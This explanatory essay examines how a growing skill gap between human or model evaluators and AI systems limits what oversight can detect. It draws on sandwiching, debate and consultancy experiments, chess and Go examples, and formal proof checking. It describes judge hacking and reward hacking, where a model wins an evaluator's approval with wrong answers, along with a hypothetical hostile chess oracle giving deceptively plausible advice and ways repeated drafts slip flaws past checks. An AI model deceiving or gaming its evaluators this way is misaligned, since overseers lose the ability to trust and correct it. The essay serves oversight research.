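# How the skill gap between evaluator and AI system limits what human oversight can detect

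## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its output by reading its answers, grading them, or choosing the better of two. Developers use these judgments to decide whether to release a system and to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system learns to give the kind of answer people prefer. Oversight works only if the evaluators can tell good work from bad, which gets harder to assume as systems become better at the work than the evaluators are.

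Chess shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose two much stronger players each suggest a move to a club player in a complicated game. One suggests capturing a pawn and the other suggests retreating a knight, and the club player has to say which move is a mistake. The mistake is the capture, which loses a rook six moves later because of a quiet reply that nobody at the club would think to consider. The club player can calculate about three moves ahead, and for three moves the capture looks excellent. The player can see the whole board and may have plenty of time, but isn't good enough to see what is wrong. This can happen even if neither adviser is lying, though people have also played games of this kind with advisers who lie on purpose.

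The claim that a skill gap limits human oversight of AI has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that the evaluator detects a smaller share of the system's errors as the skill gap between them grows. The strong form is that, beyond some gap, the evaluator's checking is no better than guessing.

The difference matters a lot in practice. If an evaluator picks the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 such evaluators who err independently is right about 98% of the time, so a developer could recover the lost detection by adding evaluators. If each evaluator is right only 50% of the time, adding more doesn't improve the vote. The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. A hundred club players looking at the position above would mostly choose the capture, all for the same reason, and their majority vote would do worse than a coin flip.

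### Evaluators, gaps and errors

An *evaluator* (or overseer) is the person or model that checks an AI system's work for problems. A *judge* is an evaluator whose verdict decides which answer is accepted or rewarded. The *skill gap* is how much better the system is than its evaluator at the task, and *skill level* is how good either of them is in absolute terms.

The claim concerns the gap in skill at the task in question, which can differ from the gap in general ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's general ability from its skill at a particular oversight game, and fits curves that relate the two, because greater general ability doesn't always bring greater skill at a task. For example, a superintelligence and a careful ten-year-old would always draw at tic-tac-toe, so the task gap is zero despite an enormous gap in general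 ability.

Evaluators can err by accepting a flaw (a *miss*) or rejecting sound work (a *false alarm*). An evaluator can avoid all misses by rejecting everything, so the number of misses alone is a poor measure of skill. Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are sound and 10 are flawed. An evaluator who approves all of them without reading scores 90% but catches no flaws. Another who catches 8 of the 10 flaws but wrongly rejects 18 sound answers scores only 80%.

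*Balanced accuracy* repairs this by averaging the share of sound work accepted and the share of flawed work rejected:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

On balanced accuracy, an evaluator who approves everything scores 50%, and the one who really checks scores 80%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend this measure in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing judges of language models, because accuracy and several other common scores shift with the proportion of good and bad answers in the sample. The strong form of the claim can also be stated precisely with this measure, as a prediction that balanced accuracy falls to 50% beyond some skill gap.

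### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

To say that detection falls "as the gap grows", one needs a unit for the gap. Much of the research borrows it from chess. An *Elo rating* is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{opponent} - \text{own})/400}}$$

Here *p* is a player's expected score per game, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. When the opponent is 400 points stronger, the exponent is 1 and *p* is 1/11. When the opponent is 200 points stronger, the exponent is 1/2. Ten to that power is about 3.16, so *p* is about 1/4.16.

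| Opponent's advantage | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9.1% |
| 800 points | 1.0% |

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating doesn't change the result. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describe the scale as arbitrary. They also list a notional difference of 800 points for a player who wins every game, since a perfect score can't show how much stronger the winner is.

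An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 24% could mean 24 wins and no draws in 100 games, or 10 wins and 28 draws. Using a database of 7.7 million games, Milvang (2024) found in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* that draws rose from 22% of games at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400. The same 200-point gap therefore produces a different mix of wins, draws and losses among strong players than among weaker ones.

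An expected score is not the same as a detection rate. A club player with an expected score of 1% against a grandmaster can still notice when the grandmaster leaves a queen open to capture, and a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues address this by using the results of oversight games to give each model two ratings, one as the overseer and one as the party trying to get past an overseer. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent should therefore win about one of these games in eleven.

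### Testing without a superhuman grader

Counting the errors an evaluator misses requires knowing which answers were wrong. If the system is better than every human, there may be no one who knows. Researchers can still test the claim by using a task with known answers and an evaluator who is less skilled at it than the system.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this in 2021 under the name *sandwiching*, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design. The system is better at the task than the non-experts in the experiment but worse than the experts. The non-experts use the method being tested to try to get reliable work out of the system, without consulting experts or reading what they have written. The experts only grade the result at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical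 training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without help from a clinician or the medical literature. These people are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can tell them afterwards how they did.

In their experiment, Bowman and colleagues used an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with and without an unreliable chat assistant. With it, they beat the assistant's score by about 10 percentage points and their unaided scores by up to 36. In each of the two groups, one of the five participants did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on reading comprehension) and also better than the model. The researchers left these two people out of the results. Excluding them makes sense because the successes of someone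 who outperforms the model don't show how well a less skilled evaluator can oversee it.

Testing the claim requires an independent measure of the evaluator's accuracy, such as an answer key. In recent experiments, both the evaluator and the system being evaluated are models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as its judge. They used the answer key only to measure how well the judge was doing, not to set rewards. When the judge solved the problems itself, it got about 66% right. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it, so the expected skill gap, with the model ahead of its judge, appeared only during training.

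Researchers also still run sandwiching experiments with people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) examines how close supervision by users who lack the expertise to check a model's plans for software can come to an expert's.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker evaluators reliably supervise stronger systems. Two test setups are common in this work. In *consultancy*, one stronger adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, to a judge who can ask questions. In *debate*, two stronger advisers argue for opposing answers before the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave their consultants the wrong answer to defend half of the time. They intended this to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters can't distinguish true answers from false ones and the training therefore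 teaches a model to sound truthful. *Judge hacking* occurs when a model in training learns to win the judge's approval with wrong answers.

In a milder test, which researchers call open consultancy, the consultant chooses which side to argue. This method has been hard to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no published experiment in which a more elaborate method beat it with human judges and a modern frontier model.

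All these designs use tasks that have an answer key, but the tasks that most need oversight, such as open-ended research, mostly don't have one. Chess is a partial exception, because computers have completely solved some endgames that still trouble the world's best players. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to find errors in recorded games. The difficulty of the position predicted errors considerably better than the player's skill or the time available. A fair test of oversight therefore has to hold the problems fixed while the skill gap changes. Stronger systems tend to get harder problems, and those may be the reason if detection drops.

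### Separating skill from time, attention and information

Evaluators also miss things for reasons that have little to do with skill, and many experiments use those reasons to create their "gap". The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues lacked information, because they had to answer questions about a short story they had never read, using arguments and brief quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, considered this too artificial and added tasks in mathematics and logic, where the judge and advisers see the same question but differ in ability.

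The distinction has consequences, because an information gap closes if the advisers show enough. Michael and colleagues saw that an endless debate could end up revealing the whole story, so they put a price on the judge's time:

$$\text{score} = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

In this formula, *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. Moving *p* from 80% to 90% gains 0.17 points, enough to offset three more rounds but not four. In the earlier chess example, there is nothing left to reveal because the club player already sees every piece.

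In one half of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants were limited by time rather than skill. The exam questions required specialist knowledge, but an educated adult could answer the reading questions after 15 to 30 minutes with the story, and participants got only five. Attention is a third limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who face more output from AI agents than they can follow, come to trust it by default, and approve requests by reflex after seeing enough of them. Expert reviewers would be subject to this too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, dividing an organisation's capacity for oversight into understanding, which takes expertise, and resources such as labour and monitoring tools.

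A rough way to tell these apart is to give the evaluator what might be missing, such as the document, more time, or fewer cases. If the evaluator then finds the errors, skill wasn't the problem. The distinction isn't sharp, because extra time can also build skill. A novice who spent a year on one chess position would learn a good deal of chess.

### Gap or level

Even if the evaluator does lack skill, there are two possible explanations for why oversight fails. On the *gap explanation*, the difference in skill causes the failure, because the system can make errors too subtle for its evaluator to see, whatever the evaluator's own level. On the *level explanation*, the evaluator's own weakness causes the failure, however skilled the system is. For example, a chess player who can't follow a six-move sequence won't see that it loses a rook, whether a strong amateur or the world champion recommended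 it. A player who can follow the sequence will catch the mistake in both cases.

If *e* is the evaluator's skill and *s* the system's, the gap explanation makes detection a function of *s* − *e*, and the level explanation makes it a function of *e* alone. With the kind of problem held fixed, they predict different things:

| Change in the test | Gap explanation | Level explanation |
|---|---|---|
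| Evaluator from 1200 to 2400, advisers from 1600 to 2800 | No change | Detection improves |
| Evaluator stays at 1200, advisers from 1600 to 2400 | Detection falls | No change |
| Evaluator from 1200 to 2000, advisers stay at 2400 | Detection improves | Detection improves |

The comparison in the bottom row is easy to run, but it can't separate the two accounts, because a better evaluator has both a higher skill level and a smaller gap. The comparison in the top row tests whether a given gap matters less among stronger parties. It requires pairs at several skill levels, with the same gap in each pair. The Elo formula can't settle this by itself because it contains only the difference in ratings, so anyone who models oversight with it has already assumed the gap explanation, at least for skill at the oversight game.

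Detection may depend on both the evaluator's skill level and the gap between evaluator and system, but the two have very different implications for training. If only the level matters, it is worth training evaluators to the standard the task demands, because they will then stay useful however strong the systems become. If only the gap matters, the same training helps temporarily, and evaluators have to keep improving for as long as the systems do.

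## How errors get past a less skilled evaluator

Whether errors go undetected because of the skill gap or the evaluator's own skill level depends on how they get past the evaluator. The usual argument has four steps. First, recognising a flaw takes part of the skill needed to avoid it. Second, a more skilled system avoids the obvious flaws, and its remaining flaws are in parts of the work the evaluator can't follow. Third, people keep the work that passes the check and discard the rest, which favours flaws the evaluator can't see. Fourth, the evaluator doesn't find out about the missed flaws and so has no reason to become less confident.

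### Recognising a flaw takes part of the skill needed to avoid it

It can nearly be proved that a club chess player must judge some pairs of moves wrongly. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves. An evaluator who could always tell which of two moves is better could compare the first move with the second, the better of those with the third, and so on, and find the best move after 29 comparisons. That evaluator could therefore play flawless chess, which a club player can't do.

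Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a related argument about prediction in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system.

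An evaluator doesn't have to predict the system's work, though, because the work already exists. Vingean uncertainty rules out only one way of checking it, comparing the system's answer with the one the evaluator would have given. Yudkowsky also argues that we can know some things about a smarter agent. Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would try to win, even though they couldn't predict its moves.

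He illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a human player writes down how likely Deep Blue is to choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks at random according to those probabilities. The player's predictions of each move are therefore the same for both programs, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason the player missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

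An evaluator who can't judge a chess move has to rely on beliefs about the player. This works for Deep Blue because everyone knows that it plays to win and plays well. It is much less useful for checking an AI system, because the purpose of the check is often to find out whether the system is competent and trying to help.

*What Money Cannot Buy* (Wentworth, 2020) applies the same thought to hiring experts. During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty scratched the arms of his wife and two children and wiped pus from a cow with cowpox into the scratches. None of them caught smallpox, then or in later waves. Louis XV of France died of the disease that May, despite having some of the most respected doctors in Europe. Wentworth argues that an enormous reward wouldn't have saved the king, because he couldn't have told Jesty from the quacks who would also have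 claimed it. Studying medicine first wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since he might have chosen a quack as his teacher.

However, the king could have paid for a trial that gave fifty people cowpox, waited for the next outbreak, and counted how many of them got smallpox. Counting takes no medical skill, and Wentworth recommends running trials. This seriously limits the argument, because the evaluator can judge results instead of reasoning when the results arrive soon enough and are easy to read. One commenter on the essay suggested that a novice can also look for the side that leaves a key point unanswered, since judging an argument is easier than discovering the truth. Others replied that some quacks specialise in "correcting" popular misconceptions, and that working out which points have been answered may take expertise too.

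The chess proof also relies on being able to list all the options. Nobody can list every possible proof of a theorem, so a person could judge proofs perfectly and still never find one. This is why checking is often easier than producing. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes false claims that are easy to detect, because they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict the source they cite, from those that take essentially the same expertise to detect as to answer correctly.

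In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely skill at checking answers follows skill at solving problems. They had 15 language models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check samples of answers from all 15. Models that solved more problems were generally better at checking too. The relation was roughly linear for problems of medium difficulty and nonlinear for hard ones. On easy problems, better solvers were almost no better at checking. Solving skill therefore seems to be part of checking skill, but how much it matters depends on the problem.

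### Flaws beyond the evaluator's reach

The club player in the earlier example can calculate three moves ahead. Most of a beginner's mistakes lose something within three moves, so the club player catches them. A master rarely makes those mistakes, and the ones a master does make might not lose a pawn until eight moves later. As the player under review gets stronger, the skill gap widens and the club player catches a smaller share of the mistakes, without having become any worse at chess.

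Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in language models. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the models checking them caught a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers. Strong models make most of their errors on hard problems, so difficulty might have caused the drop even though all the models worked on the same problems. But when the researchers sorted the problems by difficulty, they found no consistent relation between difficulty and the share of wrong answers caught, which suggests that the strong models' errors were themselves harder to see.

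*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's solutions and their own. All three found errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled nearly every step correct, whichever model had written it, and couldn't identify the two stronger models' errors.

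A person who can't follow the calculation will usually fall back on general principles. In the example of the two advisers, the principles that winning a pawn is good and that retreating wastes time both favour the losing move. The honest adviser can reply that material isn't everything, which is true, but a dishonest adviser could use the same reply to defend almost any bad move.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a player gets advice from a much stronger chess program that may have the hidden goal of making the player lose. The paper notes that a hostile program can say anything a friendly one can. To mislead the player, it needs moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. Whether a move looks good depends on how human players judge it, so the program would also need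 a model of how people think.

Miller and colleagues note two risks for the hostile program. If the opponent fails to punish the bad move and the player then notices what was wrong with it, the player will stop listening. If the program first gives good advice to win the player's trust, the player may reach a position strong enough to win without further help. A deep flaw helps the hostile program only if someone exploits it before the player understands it.

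Sometimes the evaluator lacks a fact rather than the ability to calculate. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing an 11th-century person two ways to cool a house. They might see why bringing in cold water from the river would work, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't make sense to them because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related difficulty as the *informed oversight problem*. To reward a system for good work, the overseer needs to know everything the system knows that is relevant to judging the work. In one of his examples, a system meant to create original art could submit a plagiarised picture. An overseer who has never seen the original may reward it, even if the overseer is a much better artist than the system. Arbital's *Informed oversight* makes the general point that overseeing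 a system can be hard even for an overseer who is smarter than the system. Some errors could therefore still get past the evaluator if the skill gap were closed.

There are two good reasons to doubt that flaws always become undetectable as systems improve. One is that people understand some domains well. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the example of chemistry, where we know the rules so precisely that even an extremely capable agent can't do just anything with chemicals. Knowing the rules limits the surprises that depend on unknown facts, but it doesn't help much when finding a flaw requires reasoning many steps ahead, as in chess, where club players all know the rules but differ in how far ahead they can see.

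The other, stronger reason is that a very capable system can have shallow flaws. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* describes how researchers trained an adversary to find and exploit bugs in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, rather than to play Go well in general. The adversary found a weakness that human amateurs have since learned to exploit without a computer's help. Evidently, a system doesn't always lose its shallowest flaws first as it becomes more skilled. But it took a purpose-built adversary to find this one, so a flaw that is easy to understand can still be hard to find.

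### False alarms and AlphaGo's move 37

A less skilled evaluator can also reject good work because they don't understand it. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals would almost never have played there in that position, and at first they thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now regard the move as one of the finest of the match.

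Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that if a human thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the human misjudged the moves. He compared spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to spotting a profitable pattern in stock prices with the naked eye.

AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after playing some strange moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note conceding that AlphaGo seemed to play many "stupid" moves that were too clever for humans to understand, and a few that were just stupid. An evaluator who can't tell the two kinds apart could reject every strange move and raise a false alarm at move 37, or trust every strange move and miss the blunders in game four.

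Language models also raise more false alarms where the work is harder. Zhou and colleagues found that models rejected correct answers more often on difficult problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and about 15% of those in GPT-5's.

False alarms can also make the work worse. Miller and colleagues point out that perfect play in computer-solved chess endgames sometimes looks weird to people, so a friendly adviser may have to suggest moves that both are strong and look strong. If the best move looks absurd, the adviser might do better to recommend the second-best.

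### What repeated attempts do to a good check

So far the evaluator has seen one piece of work at a time. In practice, people can ask a system for another draft whenever they reject one, and they use whichever draft passes. A small model shows why this matters. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *e* be the evaluator's skill and *d* the difficulty of noticing a flaw, both on the Elo scale, and let the chance of catching the flaw follow the Elo curve:

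$$c = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d - e)/400}}$$

An evaluator catches half of the flaws whose difficulty equals their skill, and 90% of those 382 points below it. If the system submits *N* flawed drafts and the evaluator catches each with probability *c*, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - c^N$$

With *c* = 0.9 and *N* = 10, this is 1 − 0.349, or about 65%, so an evaluator who catches nine flaws out of ten will probably let at least one through in ten attempts.

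| Evaluator's skill above flaw difficulty | Chance of catching one flawed draft | Chance that one of 10 passes | Drafts needed for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 382 points | 90% | 65% | 7 |
| 800 points | 99.0% | 9% | 70 |
| 1,200 points | 99.9% | 1% | 694 |

At the higher levels, if the evaluator gains another 400 points of skill, the system needs about ten times as many drafts. That is a lot of skill for a person to gain, whereas a language model can produce ten times as many drafts at ten times the cost.

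The model is consistent with both the gap explanation and the level explanation unless it specifies how *d*, the difficulty of the flaws, changes with the system's skill. If stronger systems leave only more difficult flaws, *d* rises with the system's skill and the gap matters. If the flaws stay equally difficult as systems improve, only the evaluator's level matters.

The formula assumes that the evaluator has an independent 90% chance of catching the flaw in each draft. Suppose instead that all ten drafts contain the same trick. An evaluator who knows the trick will reject all ten, and one who doesn't will accept the first. If 90% of evaluators know it, the chance of a flawed draft getting through stays at 10%, however many drafts the system submits. Shared errors made the club players' majority vote worse, but here the evaluator's consistency keeps extra drafts from helping the system.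 However, a system that learns from each rejection can adjust its next draft and do better than the formula predicts.

The assumption that every draft is flawed matters even more, because the evaluator also accepts sound drafts. Suppose half of 100 drafts are sound, and the evaluator catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Then 45 sound drafts and 5 flawed ones pass, so checking cuts the share of flawed work from 50% to 10%. If the same evaluator checks 1,000 drafts on a task so hard that only 10 are sound, 9 sound drafts and 99 flawed ones pass, so about 92% of the accepted work is flawed.

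Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of filtering by generating 64 answers to each problem and keeping those that a checking model accepted. With GPT-4o as the checker, filtering closed about three quarters of the performance gap between a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2 model. Filtering helped little when the model writing the answers was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. In those cases, GPT-4o was no more useful than a much weaker checker.

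Training can make a system's search for work that passes evaluation much less random, and researchers have measured the judge hacking that can result. According to the Arbital article on informed oversight, a system can safely maximise the evaluator's reward if that reward is an *efficient* estimate of the work's true value relative to the system, which roughly means that the system can't predict which way the evaluator will err. An evaluator could make many mistakes and still meet this condition. The plagiarist's overseer doesn't meet it, because the system can know that the picture is a copy and that the overseer will take it for an original.

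### Why confidence doesn't fall

An evaluator's record contains only the flaws they found. Someone who finds 12 flaws in 100 answers may have found all of them, or 12 out of 40. If the same person finds only 3 in a more capable version, the new system may make fewer mistakes, or its mistakes may be harder to see. Both cases look the same to the evaluator, who is likely to assume that the system has improved.

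Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about a chess player who can't tell how much better his opponent is. Mr. Humman, who plays in a small town, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A bystander points out that Humman would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance against someone rated 2400, and he is far below that. During the game, Humman can see how fast the visitor moves, and is impressed, but he can't see that the moves are better than his own. He thinks either player could win until he loses his last rook, and afterwards he attributes the result to luck.

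The story is fiction, and Yudkowsky wrote Humman to be wrong, so it can't show how common Humman's error is. One reader objected that a leading player in a town with a thriving chess club would know much more about chess than Humman does. But the story does make the claim precise. People can rank those less skilled than themselves because they can see the mistakes, but they have trouble telling someone slightly better than themselves from someone vastly better because they see few mistakes in either case.

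The AlphaGo match offers some evidence, though it is ambiguous. High-ranking professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee was doing well until play shifted in AlphaGo's favour. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had instead been falling steadily while the board looked even. After the fourth game, he acknowledged that the even-looking positions might have been a quirk of AlphaGo's search method.

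Chess players can correct their overconfidence by playing rated games. After a hundred, Humman would know how strong he is, even if he never understood why he lost. An organisation can test its evaluators in a similar way by mixing work with known flaws into what they review and counting how many flaws they catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. But people can only plant flaws they know about. If the system's own flaws are harder to see than the planted ones, the test will overstate the evaluator's ability to catch them.

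## Where skill is not what limits detection

Evaluators catch or miss some errors for reasons unrelated to their skill. With a pocket calculator, an evaluator can confirm an answer they could never have found themselves, so there is no need to close the skill gap. Closing it wouldn't help when a flaw leaves no evidence in the material under review, because even the best expert couldn't find it.

### Answers that are easy to check

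Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Finding those prime factors from 8,633 alone may take 24 divisions. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible.

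A forced checkmate in three moves is similar. Suppose each side always has about 30 legal moves. Someone looking for the mate by trying everything has to cover three attacking moves and two replies, which makes 30⁵ sequences, or about 24 million. Someone checking a written solution only has to try the defender's replies, because the solution gives each of the attacker's moves. That leaves 30², or 900 sequences, and usually far fewer because a king in check has few legal replies. The checker needs patience and knowledge of the rules, but doesn't have to be good at chess.

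In both examples the answer comes with evidence that anyone can test by following a rule. The claim that a quiet move is best usually lacks such evidence, because the reasons for it depend on judging the positions the move leads to. A club player can therefore check every forced mate correctly and still sometimes misjudge which of two moves is better, as shown earlier.

### What a proof checker can and can't settle

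Checking proofs in mathematics journals takes training because they leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the software most mathematicians use for this. Its *kernel*, a program much smaller than the proofs it handles, tests whether each step follows from the rules, so it can check proofs it couldn't have come up with. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one such kernel checks Lean's entire mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

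Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger case. The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 1,500 days to read it.

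The translation exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial was in the proof of the unbalanced group theorem, a key step. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way. The faulty argument had stood in the literature for 40 years, in a field where both readers and writers were experts, so a large skill gap can't explain why it survived.

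The kernel verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

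For the classification, the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The blog's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the proof by far the best evidence that they are right. The proof is evidence that no definition accidentally leaves out a real group, since the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false. But it wouldn't expose a definition so broad that it let in groups that don't belong. Formal checking has cut what humans need to read from 43.1 million lines to about 5,600, but reading those lines properly takes someone who knows what the sporadic groups are.

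It also matters which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that a successful check doesn't validate the written argument either, because an AI system can change the argument while translating it. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The formal theorem is still proved if it is stated correctly, but someone still has to check the paper's own reasoning.

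Proof checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel because of a bug, and a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated one. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after someone reported the kernel bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency.

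An AI system that makes enough attempts may find another bug in the checker, just as repeated drafts can get past a human evaluator. But developers can fix a bug once for all later proofs, and separately written checkers are less likely to have the same bug. By contrast, the hundred club players in the earlier example all had the same blind spot, which nobody could patch.

### Wentworth and Christiano on delegated work

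Most work doesn't come with a formal proof, and people disagree about how far these examples generalise. Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking is easier than producing because they consider a biased selection of problems. Computer scientists who think about this mostly study NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They widely believe that some of these problems are hard to solve (P ≠ NP), but that doesn't show that checking is easier than producing for problems outside the class.

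Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that the intuition comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. He compared the halting problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to tell whether a pile barely over six inches is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one. An evaluator can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

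Wentworth didn't think this would work against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't. The evaluator has to correctly judge any program the adversary might send. On this view, reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. It also holds that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

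Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but argued that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem, and that a vulnerability which is very hard to find can be easy to confirm once someone points it out. Debate relies on the same idea, with an opposing adviser who points out the problems. After looking at results from the Underhanded C contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, Christiano thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly when shown them. Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice the counterexamples that fooled them. Christiano's reply is a good one for software, where anyone who doubts a reported vulnerability can watch someone use it to attack the system.

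Another commenter raised a problem that this doesn't solve. People who want to rely on a system need assurance that no flaws remain, and confirming that is much harder than confirming that a reported flaw is real.

The disagreement depends largely on how much is lost by rejecting work that is hard to check. The loss is often small for a program, because someone can rewrite it more clearly, but it can be large for a Go move. If Google DeepMind's researchers had made AlphaGo replace every move that professionals couldn't follow, it would not have played move 37. Christiano's policy reduces misses by accepting more false alarms, which works well when plenty of good work is also easy to understand.

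### Finding faults without knowing the right answer

An evaluator can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that break simple logical rules. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules of chess. At least one of those evaluations must be wrong, and an evaluator can see this without the chess skill needed to tell which.

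They also had GPT-4 forecast sports records. The 100-metre world record can only fall, so hypothetical forecasts of 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035 cannot both be right. GPT-4 made inconsistent forecasts of this kind.

When a consistency check uses a correctly chosen rule and flags two answers, at least one of them is almost always wrong, though the check doesn't identify which. But it can miss many errors. For example, a chess engine that rated every position as exactly equal would be useless, yet it would pass a test that compares its ratings of equivalent boards. The method is therefore good for showing that a superhuman system makes mistakes, but it gives little assurance that a particular answer is sound.

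In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for mistakes made by the Go program KataGo. They reported that their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but that human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, could easily beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, so a rating gap based on ordinary play wouldn't have predicted who would find KataGo's weakness.

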